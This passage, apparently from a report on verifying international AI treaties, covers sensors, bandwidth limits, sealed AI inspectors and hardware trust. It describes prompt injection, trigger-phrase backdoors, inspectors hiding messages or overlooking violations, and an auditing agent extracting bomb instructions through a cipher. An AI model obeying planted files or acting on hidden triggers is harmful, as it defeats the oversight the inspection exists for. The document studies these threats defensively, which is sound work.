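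Over 2,000 simulated days of honest work, this rule gave three false alarms. It caught 87 per cent of training runs within a day even under the most effective disguise, which had escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of single readings. In small-scale tests, that disguise also forced the Prover to use 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. The rule assumes that honest readings are independent, but at a real site, one unusual permitted job could make readings look suspicious all day.

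Whatever the rate, people will have to decide which alarms deserve a visit.

### The sensor as a leak

A sensor detailed enough to recognise training may also pick up secrets through side channels, unintended signals that security researchers have mostly studied as a means of attack. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered the structure of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text by exploiting the mixture-of-experts design. In this design, each token activates only some parts of the model, and which parts it activates gives clues to the words.

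Even a coarse meter reveals something about a model and how it is trained. The time between training steps depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each step and how the developer divides the work among chips. A rival who knew that time and the number of chips could estimate how much computation goes into each step. Memory use, one of the readings Rahman and Tajdari describe as privacy-preserving, gives a rough idea of a model's size.

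The amount of data that leaves the site sets an upper limit on the leak. At 16 bits a reading, different arrangements would produce:

| What the Verifier receives | Data per day |
|---|---|
| The current of one chip, recorded as in Kimpson's experiment (200,000 readings a second) | 35 gigabytes |
| The power of a whole site, twice a second | 0.35 megabytes |
| "Alarm" or "no alarm" every hour from each of 100,000 chips | 0.3 megabytes |
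| One verdict a day for the whole site | 1 bit |

Most of the 35 gigabytes is noise, so recordings of the current reveal far less about the model than their size would imply. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much their own recordings would reveal. The table also shows that hourly alarms from every chip produce about as much data in total as the site's power meter. A dishonest Verifier who had rigged the sensors could use one hour's alarms to send out a page about a training method, but would need about 9,000 years to send a terabyte of weights.

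Sampling less often is the easiest way to limit what sensors reveal, and up to a point the readings remain about as useful. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 barely reduced their accuracy, because most of the useful signal changes fairly slowly. Someone might still be able to recover a model's structure from the remaining 40,000 or so readings a second, so the parties would want to test this by attacking their own sensors before installing them. Measuring a whole rack or building instead of single chips also hides detail, since the signals of many chips blur together. It requires fewer sensors too, whereas Baker and colleagues estimate that one sensor per chip could mean making and installing millions of devices. However, fewer sensors leave more room for hidden work.

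Another remedy is to record in full detail but process the data inside the sensor, as an information barrier does with warhead measurements. Kimpson's monitor reduces about a million readings in each window to 25 numbers, then to one score, and finally to a decision on whether to raise an alarm. If all this happened in a sealed box, only the alarm would have to leave it. But an honest Prover who set off an alarm could not clear itself without releasing more information. The box could keep the raw recording for a while and give the Verifier a hash of it, so that a trusted cluster could examine the recording later if the parties agreed.

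The Prover also has to prevent the sensor from sending out anything else. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices only on site and under supervision, as the IAEA does with some of its equipment, and that the Prover take apart a random sample of them to look for hidden functions.

Shielding the machines with a metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, blocks radio waves, so nobody outside, including the Verifier, can listen in. It doesn't stop signals that travel along power cables, which need filters. If the Verifier needs an antenna, such as the one that Kimpson and colleagues suggest for reading the chips' clock speed, the parties would have to put it inside the cage and control the cable that comes out. If they filter that cable too heavily, they lose the measurement, and if they filter it too lightly, it could carry protected information out.

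### Slow connections between chips

The parties could avoid much of this by limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between chips, to make large training runs physically impractical. Like checks for fast cables, this relies on the assumption that inference needs much less traffic than training, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* spells out. Inspectors can check such a limit by looking at the cables and measuring the data flow, without seeing any code.

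*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests disconnecting the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and replacing them with ordinary ones that carry 100 megabytes. Simple taps could enforce an even lower limit of 100 kilobytes. Suppose the racks have to exchange one terabyte of changes to a model's weights:

| Speed of the connection | Time to send one terabyte |
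|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |

A training run with hundreds of thousands of steps would be impractical at either of the lower speeds if every step needed such an exchange. The slowest connection could still carry about 25,000 tokens of plain text per second, but not video.

Inference on a large model still needs fast connections among the chips that hold it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing data centres into "pods" just big enough to serve a model of an agreed maximum size. Each pod would have limited memory, storage and bandwidth to the outside. Pods for the largest models would have to be fairly big. Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Fable has six trillion weights. At 8 bits each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 32 chips with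 192 gigabytes apiece, and handling users' requests would take more.

A Prover could use such a pod to train a smaller model. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 32 of them would take 3.6 days to complete a run of 10²² operations, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval. A run of 10²⁴ operations, which the draft bans, would take about a year. Bandwidth limits therefore work best against the largest runs, and only as long as nobody finds a good way to train across many pods that rarely exchange data. They also do little to limit reinforcement learning, since each pod could do most of that work alone.

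## Could an AI system act as the inspector?

Power readings can reveal training and cable limits can restrict it, but neither shows what data a model was trained on. A treaty might forbid both sides from training models on detailed instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. Checking compliance would require reading the training data, and the Prover would not want a foreign expert to do that. An AI system could instead read the data on a sealed machine, choose further checks as it went, and release only an answer in an agreed form. The parties would then erase the machine's memory.

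### What an AI inspector adds

Baker and colleagues point out that AI agents, unlike fixed software, could devise new tests as they learned, and that the parties could wipe an agent's memory, which they couldn't do with a human inspector. The researchers were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this, so they worked out their detailed methods for fixed software.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the idea "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", though no mathematical proof guarantees secrecy. They propose an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together to test each other's models. Thorough testing can require repeated experiments, further training of the model, and direct access to its weights. A state is very unlikely to let a rival's staff do this, but it might let a jointly built machine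 do it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such systems would take one to four years to develop.

*If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar design for users' requests. The computer that reruns sampled traffic may also analyse it in any way before releasing a fixed, signed message.

AI systems can also read far more than people. Suppose a training set contains 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 85,000 years. A model that uses 16 billion weights for each token needs about 32 billion operations to read one. On a trusted cluster of 100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reading the whole set would take:

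15 trillion × 32 billion ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 4.8 million seconds, or 56 days.

A random 1 per cent sample would take about 13 hours.

### Searching a training set for banned material

Scher and Thiergart discuss a rule much like the one on weapons instructions. They think it would be fairly easy to follow but harder to verify. The parties would also have to define the dangerous knowledge before training, and the definition itself could help to spread it. An inspection might go as follows:

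1. The Prover gives the Verifier a hash of the training set. Reruns of sampled training steps confirm that the declared model learned from that set.
2. Both sides approve the inspecting model, its instructions, its time limit and the answers it may give.
3. The Prover loads the training set and the trained model into the trusted cluster.
4. The inspector searches for obvious terms, then reads random samples. It comes across 40,000 documents that look like random letters, suspects a cipher and writes a program to decode them. It then questions the trained model in the same cipher.
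5. It chooses one of the approved answers.
6. A short fixed program checks that the answer is on the list and releases it at a set time. The parties then erase the cluster.

A fixed search for the names of nerve agents would have missed the coded documents.

The list could contain eight answers:

- Compliant.
- Not compliant, because the data contains banned material in plain text.
- Not compliant, because the data contains banned material in disguise.
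- Not compliant, because the model has banned knowledge that the data can't explain.
- Undecided, because some files are unreadable.
- Undecided, because files are missing.
- Undecided, because time ran out.
- Undecided, because of a technical fault.

Choosing one of eight answers conveys at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. The table shows how quickly the total grows if the parties allow more detail.

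| What the inspector may release | Bits per inspection | Bits in ten years of weekly inspections |
|---|---|---|
| "Compliant" or "not compliant" | 1 | 520 |
| One of eight answers | 3 | 1,560 |
| One of eight answers and the number of one file in a million | 23 | 11,960 |
| One page of free text | up to 24,000 | up to 12.5 million |

The file number would be useful because the parties would know where to look next. The page of text is much riskier because even an honest report would describe the Prover's data, and a rigged inspector could hide a message in its choice of words.

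The release time has to be fixed because timing can carry information too. If the inspector could answer in any of the week's 168 hours, its choice of hour could convey another 7.4 bits, more than twice as much as the answer itself.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) shows how much work it takes to keep free-text answers from revealing secrets. Duddu and He had models with 7 to 9 billion weights answer questions about private documents inside secure enclaves. The enclaves alone did not stop the models from quoting or paraphrasing secrets, so Duddu and He trained the models to resist quoting and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that revealed secrets. They also made every answer take the same time to produce, so that the timing would not reveal its length.

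They report negligible leakage after these changes. However, they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether paraphrased secrets had leaked, so the judge could have missed the same leaks as the filter. The filter also needed a list of sensitive items in advance, which would be hard to write for a laboratory's unpublished ideas.

If an AI inspector may only give answers from a fixed list, a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that limit. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype that runs a publicly downloadable model in a secure enclave, follows a plan that both parties have signed, and can limit the output to a single bit. It has run example plans, but its developers were still looking for people with real problems to try it on.

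### How well AI agents have done as auditors

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a task close to the example. AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and an attacker can use this to remove a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues prepared eight models with such attacks and five with harmless fine-tuning. Each training example in the attacks looked harmless on its own.

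The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and write programs. It chose its own checks and gave a final risk score from 0 to 10. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three coded examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave instructions.

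Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in all. Detection depended on how many false alarms they were willing to accept:

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | Attacks detected with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
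| Only the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, questions to both models, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with summaries of the data and its own programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best detection rate, 56.2 per cent, is unreliable because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, detection with all the tools falls to 6.2 per cent. The low scores for reading the data alone suggest that an inspector should be able to question the trained model, even if the rule concerns only the data.

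Suppose one training set in 20 breaks the rule, and an inspector catches 56.2 per cent of violations with 1 per cent false alarms. After a verdict of "compliant", the probability of a violation is still:

0.05 × 0.438 ÷ (0.05 × 0.438 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 2.3 per cent.

A "compliant" verdict only about halves the original 5 per cent probability of a violation. A "not compliant" verdict would be more informative, raising it to 75 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but a government would also try harder than these attackers. Egler and colleagues took the attacks from earlier research, so none were designed to fool this auditor.

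An AI inspector may also refuse to do the job. Egler and colleagues did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to process ciphers or material on weapons of mass destruction. To enforce the rule on weapons instructions, the parties would need a model without those safeguards and would have to guard it closely.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for testing AI investigators. Its investigating agent did best with tools that helped it question a model from outside. Some other tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use. Egler and colleagues also found that extra tools did not always help, so the parties can't assume that an inspector with more access will catch more violations.

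Checking compliance with a whole law is harder than looking for one kind of attack. According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), automated inspectors for AI laws have relied mostly on documents and logs, and researchers have not yet built one that examines models, data and documents together.

### Who chooses and trains the inspector?

Neither government would accept an inspector that the other had trained in secret. Harack and colleagues describe how a Prover could lock a model's dangerous abilities behind a password so that ordinary tests would not find them. A government could similarly train the inspector to answer "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appears in the data.

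Finding the trigger by trying out phrases would be impractical. Four random words from a list of 10,000 make 10¹⁶ combinations, and testing all of them at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Harack and colleagues think that examining the training code and data might reveal such a trigger. That is a good reason to build the inspector jointly, as Scher and Thiergart propose, because both sides could then see everything that went into it.

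The parties could save time by choosing a public model, but its developer might have trained hidden behaviours into it. *AuditBench* includes models trained to have secret geopolitical loyalties, so this is possible.

A comment on *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests using five models from developers in five countries and releasing only the majority's answer. If each model had an independent 20 per cent chance of being rigged, the chance that at least three were rigged would be 5.8 per cent. That chance would be higher if some of the countries were allies or the developers had copied from one another.

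A model could also be untrustworthy even if nobody rigged it. Scher and Thiergart warn that models capable enough to carry out an inspection may not be trustworthy enough to do so. This would be a problem for a treaty that exists because governments fear losing control of advanced AI. *AuditBench* includes models trained to oppose AI regulation, and an inspector that had picked up such a tendency by accident might overlook violations.

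Sealing the inspector in and limiting its output would leave it few ways to do harm other than giving a wrong answer, which could allow a dangerous project to continue. The parties might therefore prefer an older model that they had studied for longer, even though it would miss more.

### Files that mislead the inspector

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and can confuse the two. A Prover could exploit this by adding a document stating that the treaty organisation had already cleared the next 40,000 files. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Egler and colleagues also expect attackers to add training documents solely to distract the auditor.

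The Prover is unusually well placed to trick an AI inspector because it supplies the data. If it also has a copy of the inspector, it can privately test thousands of versions of a file until one works. If the trick succeeds, no person on the other side sees the file. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a capable model as a trusted third party, but they warn that open models make this kind of preparation easier. They also acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because they depend on how the model behaves.

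Keeping the model secret from the Prover would make rehearsal harder, but the model could then be rigged to leak information. In an example from the comment that suggests five models, a rigged inspector checks whether a company uses a particular training method and, if so, reports a false violation. The company would win its appeal, but the Verifier would have learned that it uses the method. The comment suggests that leaking a few bits this way may be acceptable, but a few bits could be enough for a rival that had already narrowed down the possibilities.

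If the Prover has the model, it can repeat the inspection and check that the approved model produced the answer that left the cluster. This is the Prover's best protection against a rigged machine, but having the model also lets the Prover practice deceiving it.

One compromise would be to approve ten models and pick one at random after the Prover has committed to its data. A trick that worked on three of them would then succeed 30 per cent of the time. It would also stay in the committed records, where better models could later detect it. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar rule for secret algorithms and tests, under which anything a party submits must also undergo tests developed later.

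None of these experiments measured how often a determined Prover could fool an inspector. Duddu and He tested hostile questions about honest documents, but in an inspection, such a Prover would design the documents themselves to fool the inspector. Egler and colleagues used attacks meant to corrupt a model, not to deceive its auditor.

A commenter on Cankaya's system overview worries that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating Prover could persuade the Verifier to ignore real ones. The auditor-in-a-box prototype's developers propose an appeal in which the accused party submits more evidence, or a better question, to the same sealed machine. A public ledger would record failed appeals, so others could see if the party kept trying excuses until one worked.

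If the inspector can't read an old file and nobody remembers what it contains, an honest company may have no evidence to submit against a false accusation. The argument that such evidence always exists somewhere therefore seems too optimistic for this example.

### Can the parties prove that the inspector has forgotten?

Harack and colleagues point out that one can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. Reading a document doesn't change a language model's weights. The text stays in the machine's working memory and storage, along with the AI inspector's notes and any programs it has written. If the parties clear all of this and reload the original model, it starts the next inspection with no knowledge of the last one.

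Deleting an AI inspector's chat history would not be enough to erase its memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested two commercial AI agents and found that, after the researchers deleted the chat history, both still held facts about users that did not appear in the memory users could see. Companies design those agents to remember people, so an inspector's memory should be easier to erase, but the parties can't rely on the software's own report of what it has stored.

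The hardware might also retain information after an inspection. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips aren't guaranteed to clear everything between jobs, so operators have to isolate them and switch the power off and on. Drives keep their contents even without power, and were the main obstacle in Amodo's memory wipe. The parties could run the inspector on a machine without drives, or destroy the drives while both sides watch. The Verifier would also want nothing left behind, because its secret test questions might be on the machine.

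Erasure also prevents the inspector from learning from experience. A human inspector who had found coded documents at one site would look for them at the next. The parties could let an AI inspector pass on a short lesson, such as "check for ciphers", but the lesson, like the verdict, would have to come from an agreed list.

### Who checks the inspector's instructions?

As with zero-knowledge proofs, the agreed answer can itself be protected information. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that tests whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A yes-or-no answer would reveal a weakness in the Prover's defences. An AI inspector makes such questions easier to ask, because the Verifier could hide one in a long set of instructions.

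As with secret test code, the Prover needs some way to check the instructions without learning how to pass. The auditor-in-a-box prototype addresses a similar problem by having a model check the questions against a published policy before the inspection starts. But someone then has to check that model, and whatever checks it. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They do not claim to solve it, but they suggest five partial remedies:

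- People from neutral states could examine the secret tests.
- The parties could check secret tests with public software, which a cheat would have to spend effort to evade.
- Several organisations could develop their own checks and compare the results.
- The parties could occasionally replace part of a secret test with a public equivalent. If the results changed sharply, the Verifier might have lied about the test's purpose.
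- The Verifier could commit to its test before learning how the Prover will check it.

The last remedy works only once for each check, because the Verifier can prepare its next test to pass any check it has already seen. Neutral examiners could keep their methods secret. They would also need to read only the inspector's instructions, which would reveal much less about the Prover than its training data would.

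## How can both sides trust the inspection equipment?

Approving an AI inspector's instructions achieves little if someone has altered the machine that runs them. Network taps, power sensors and trusted clusters are also vulnerable to tampering. The Prover worries that a device from the Verifier contains a hidden transmitter, or a switch that could shut down the data centre on command. The Verifier worries that the Prover, who owns the building and may be alone with the device for months, has altered it to show compliance regardless of what the chips are doing.

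### Certification and authentication

In arms control, certification is how the host, here the Prover, satisfies itself that equipment is safe to use in its facility and won't reveal secrets outside the agreement. Authentication is how the Verifier satisfies itself that the equipment gives true results. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* reduces both to one test: the device must do what the parties agreed and have "no additional functionality". A device with a hidden radio would fail, as would one with a hidden switch that forces a "compliant" result.

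Authentication and certification are each fairly easy alone. According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Whoever goes last could add something after the other side's check. Buying equipment from a shop doesn't solve this. Brotz counts a device as coming from whichever party last had sole control of it, so a power meter that the Prover bought and stored overnight counts as the Prover's.

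MacArthur and colleagues propose this way out:

1. Both sides design the device together and ban "black boxes", meaning any part that one of them doesn't fully understand.
2. The Prover certifies several identical copies.
3. The Verifier picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy on site, then use it.

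The Prover can let the Verifier take one copy home because that copy has never measured anything secret. This avoids the problem that the British and Norwegian partners couldn't solve with their warhead detector. The Verifier still has to assume that the copy it examined matches the one it left behind, and both sides have to keep track of every copy throughout. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practicalities of random selection are not well understood. Seven years later, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reported in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that nearly thirty years of work had not produced a warhead detector that both sides would accept.

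The joint test should be easier for computing equipment than for warhead detectors. A realistic test of a warhead detector takes kilograms of plutonium, and the host would know which test object was inside. To test a network tap, the Verifier can make up a file on the spot, send it through and compare the resulting hash with one it calculated itself. A hidden switch in the tap could still respond only to a signal that none of the tests contain.

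### Which remedy answers which fear

Most of the proposed remedies help one side more than the other:

| Remedy | How it reassures the Prover | How it reassures the Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, open design | There are few places to hide a transmitter | There are few places to hide a switch |
| Joint manufacture | Its engineers see every part go in | Its engineers do too |
| Random choice of which units to install and which to take apart | The Verifier can't count on a rigged unit getting through | The Prover can't either |
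| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardly at all, since it controls the building | Opening the device leaves a trace |
| No outside connection | The device can't send out secrets or receive a command to cause damage | Nobody can alter the device from a distance |
| Fixed amount and format of output | There is little room for hidden messages | Hardly at all |
| Duplicate devices, one from each side | It can check what the Verifier's device sends | It can rely on a device of its own |

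Kütt and Glaser took simplicity furthest by building their warhead detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. One earlier American detector had run on Windows XP. The Apple's 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip and rebuilt its circuit from individual transistors, so any secret addition would be hard to hide. The chip's designers could also hardly have planned a backdoor for a use that nobody had yet imagined. In laboratory tests with radioactive sources, the prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

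A chip like the 6502 is far too slow to monitor a data centre's traffic. A 100-gigabit link delivers 12.5 billion bytes a second, or 12,500 for every tick of the chip's one-megahertz clock. But the chip could easily check that an AI inspector's answer is one of eight on an agreed list, and the Prover's secrecy depends heavily on that check. The parties could therefore keep the last device before the exit very simple, even if the machines behind it are complex.

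The Verifier's trust in the equipment depends heavily on the enclosure. It might include a physical unclonable function, a random feature of the material that nobody can reproduce, so that a forger can't replace a broken enclosure with a perfect copy. Harack and colleagues point out that most such measures don't compromise the Prover's secrecy, but they consider it very difficult to make these measures work against a state willing to spend time and money defeating them.

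As a further safeguard, the Verifier could send the device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds that only a device holding the original secret key could answer. Any interruption in the answers would suggest tampering. This fails if the Prover has copied the key, and it needs a connection to the device, which the Prover would rather not allow. Baker and colleagues note a similar conflict between challenges and isolation from outside networks. The challenges could perhaps come from a second Verifier machine inside the building, but that machine would also need protection.

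### Taking a random sample apart

Seals and tests can't show everything inside a device. A full examination usually destroys it, so the parties would buy more units than they need and open some of them. Suppose they buy 100 sensors, of which the Prover has secretly altered five, and the Verifier picks 20 at random to take apart. The Verifier misses the alteration only if all five altered units are among the 80 that stay closed. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

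1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 68 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered sensor, the Verifier would have to open 45 of the 100. As with sampled records, a much larger batch requires few extra checks. If 5 per cent of 10,000 sensors were altered, opening 60 would be enough.

Opening a sample of units works badly when a single altered unit can do harm. If one of the 100 units has been altered, opening 20 finds it 20 per cent of the time. Altering one power sensor among thousands would gain a Prover almost nothing, but one rigged machine inside a trusted cluster might have access to all the secrets that pass through it. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished hardware can't guard against this kind of threat.

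Examiners also have to recognise the alterations they see. If they miss half of them, the 68 per cent in the example falls to 41 per cent. Brotz suggests measuring examiners' ability beforehand by having one organisation alter some of its circuit designs and another try to identify the altered ones without being told which they are. Brotz also suggests that examiners compare the product with the agreed requirements at every stage, from the circuit diagram to the finished board, because a finished device is harder to judge. Many of the tools for these comparisons don't exist yet.

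### Why AI chips are harder to trust

AI chips are harder to secure than sensors because they have to be fast, and are therefore complicated, while a sensor can be slow and simple. This weakens the case for using the chips' built-in security features, such as secure enclaves, which could otherwise give the Verifier the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues examined that option in 2025 and thought that neither current chips nor the next generation was likely to be secure enough.

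A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image all of them without destroying the chip, and no one can prove that two chips are identical. A hardware backdoor, a hidden function built into the chip, can also be tiny. One type changes only the impurities that control how a transistor behaves and leaves the layout as designed.

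Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different depth. The examiners would then know whether the chip matched its design, but they would still have to show that the design contained no backdoor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors review the designs and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them. Inspectors who opened only a few chips would be likely to find only widespread tampering. If one chip in 100 had a backdoor, inspectors who opened ten would find a backdoor less than 10 per cent of the time.

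Reviewing chip designs also creates a confidentiality problem, because the designs are among the most valuable secrets of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Baker and colleagues point out that many of these designs have reportedly been stolen already, so the companies might lose less than they fear. Even with full access, the checks would leave gaps. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences against tampering from design to manufacture and finds none sufficient by itself. It recommends combining several, using the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do most harm, and giving the work to neutral verifiers.

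A flaw in the instructions a chip uses to start up is permanent, because they are set at the factory and no software update can change them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A flawed sensor or tap would be far cheaper to replace.

Chip companies also seem to do too little to find such flaws before the chips go on sale. Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said at the time that it had no programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely pay more than $100,000, and an intelligence service could presumably outbid them. Harack and colleagues propose publishing the designs of verification equipment and offering substantial prizes for finding flaws, because even the United States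 and China might miss some.

Baker and colleagues collected a discouraging record of hardware security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use for enclaves and the keys behind them. But both examples concern ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and the number of vulnerabilities found depends partly on how hard a company searches. Security can also improve. Breaking the start-up protection of iPhones was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years.

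Nvidia's enclaves have also improved since then. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor, but not data in the chip's own memory or on the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, closes both gaps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that protect weights and users' requests in memory and on every link.

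That should satisfy a company that rents chips and distrusts the owner of the building. It would reassure a rival state much less, because the state would still have to trust the manufacturer's keys. Recent research mostly assumes that the manufacturer is honest. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) is about using strangers' computers safely, yet it assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as promised and that Intel's checking service is honest. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models and their data, trusts the H100 and excludes physical attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the chip, though a Prover that owns the building would have plenty of time to try both.

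### Does anyone need a chip that both sides trust?

Cankaya and colleagues argue that the parties can avoid the problem if each side uses its own processors to check the other's, as their gateway does with hashes. Both sides then need to trust only the glass splitters and similar parts.

Comparing the outputs of two devices seems to work for hashes, because each hash has only one correct value and any extra bit would show. It works less well for sensors. Two power meters on the same cable never give exactly the same reading, so a rigged meter could hide a message in the last digits, and the other side would take it for noise. Reducing the output to "alarm" or "no alarm" leaves much less room for a hidden message, although the two meters would still sometimes disagree when a reading is close to the threshold. The comparison also fails if the Verifier keeps the test program secret, because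 the Prover then can't repeat the calculation.

If two devices disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third party's device could help, as in the trusted cluster, but two matching results could still mislead if the devices that produced them came from the same factory and shared a flaw. A country without its own chip industry would have to buy processors abroad, perhaps from a company in the country it is inspecting. A country that makes its own chips could still make chips with security flaws, since researchers have broken even dedicated security devices.

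A harder problem is that the Verifier's processor has to read the Prover's data to hash it. The Prover can check what the processor sends down the cable, but the processor might also store the data or transmit it by radio. The Prover would therefore have to shield the room, search everyone who leaves and keep the processor there after use. The Verifier has to be sure that the Prover's chips have no other way to send out results. Cankaya and colleagues say that their whole design depends on this, and leave the physical monitoring to others.

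The parties probably don't need a chip that both trust, as long as they have a room, cables and glass parts that both trust. People need to be on site to establish that trust.

### What people still have to do

Someone from each side has to watch the installation, follow every cable to its end and confirm that the taps cover all of them. Harack and colleagues expect this to take many inspectors at first. Inspectors would return when the Prover replaced equipment, when the Verifier suspected a violation, and for random checks. The first installation is the safest time to let them in, because there are fewer secrets to see if they finish before the Prover loads any models or data. Later visits need managed access precautions, such as escorts and covered screens.

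People also have to apply the seals and check them, since unchecked seals don't deter tampering. The room with the trusted cluster probably needs guards as well as cameras. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one guard at the door takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and illness. If each side posts its own guard, one room needs ten people. The guards don't have to see any records, so a bribed guard can't simply describe the Prover's secrets to a rival. But a bribed guard could let someone in to tamper with the equipment, which is a good reason to choose guards from different backgrounds and have them watch each other.

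An attacker can practise privately on copies of the equipment, especially if the designs are public. But at the real facility, the same attack would have to get past the guards, the cameras, the seals and the other side's duplicate device without leaving a trace.

Finally, specialists have to take the sampled devices apart. Each side needs its own laboratories with electron microscopes, because neither would accept the other's word that a device was clean. If the specialists find an unexplained component, they have to work out whether it is a backdoor or a part the factory substituted when the usual one ran out.

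## How should the work be divided between people and machines?

Some inspection tasks require a person, such as finding out why a factory substituted a part, while others require a machine, such as fingerprinting a year of network traffic. Many tasks could be done by either. For example, the parties could use people, fixed software or an AI inspector to judge whether a set of records shows permitted work.

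### Three kinds of examiner

Baker and colleagues compare these three, while Harack and colleagues ask when automated checks need a person's help. With later evidence added, the comparison looks like this:

| | People | Fixed software | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they disclose | Anything they see and remember | Only the agreed output, if the machine is secure | Only the agreed output, if the machine is secure |
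| What they can detect | Hidden rooms, odd behaviour and lies, but little of what is in the data | Violations its designers anticipated, in huge amounts of data | Some disguised violations too, though AI auditors missed many in tests |
| How they handle the unexpected | They ask more questions | It reports an error or notices nothing | It devises new checks |
| Readiness | Available now | Prototypes of some parts | Early prototypes of uncertain reliability |
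| Cost at scale | Grows with every site | Low once someone has built it | Needs secured AI chips |
| Ways to corrupt them | Bribes, threats, loyalty to a government | Hidden flaws, false inputs | Hidden flaws, false inputs, misleading files, rigged training |
| Who answers for a mistake | The inspector and the inspector's employer | Both sides, since both approved the code | Both sides, though neither may be able to explain the error |

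Human inspectors with AI expertise are expensive because the AI industry competes to hire them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Twenty such engineers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, nearly 7 per cent of the price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 apiece. Cankaya estimates that tapping the outside links of a $500 million data centre would cost less than $50,000. The real difference in cost between people and machines is smaller, because taps are useless without a trusted cluster and guards, and counting servers doesn't take an expert.

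Both groups of researchers want machines to do most of the checking, but they would restrict people differently. Baker and colleagues would limit what an auditor learns, perhaps to a yes or no and a hint about which part of a declaration to recheck. Harack and colleagues would let an assessor see much more but send out only one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from outside the building.

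Harack and colleagues think the Verifier would trust a person with good tools somewhat more than the tools alone. They think people could fill in until the software is ready, give an overall judgement, challenge the software's results, and take over when it reports a problem. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. However, Harack and colleagues doubt that a person would find much in an enormous training set that the tools had missed. They are more hopeful about short documents, such as a plan for how a company will use a model.

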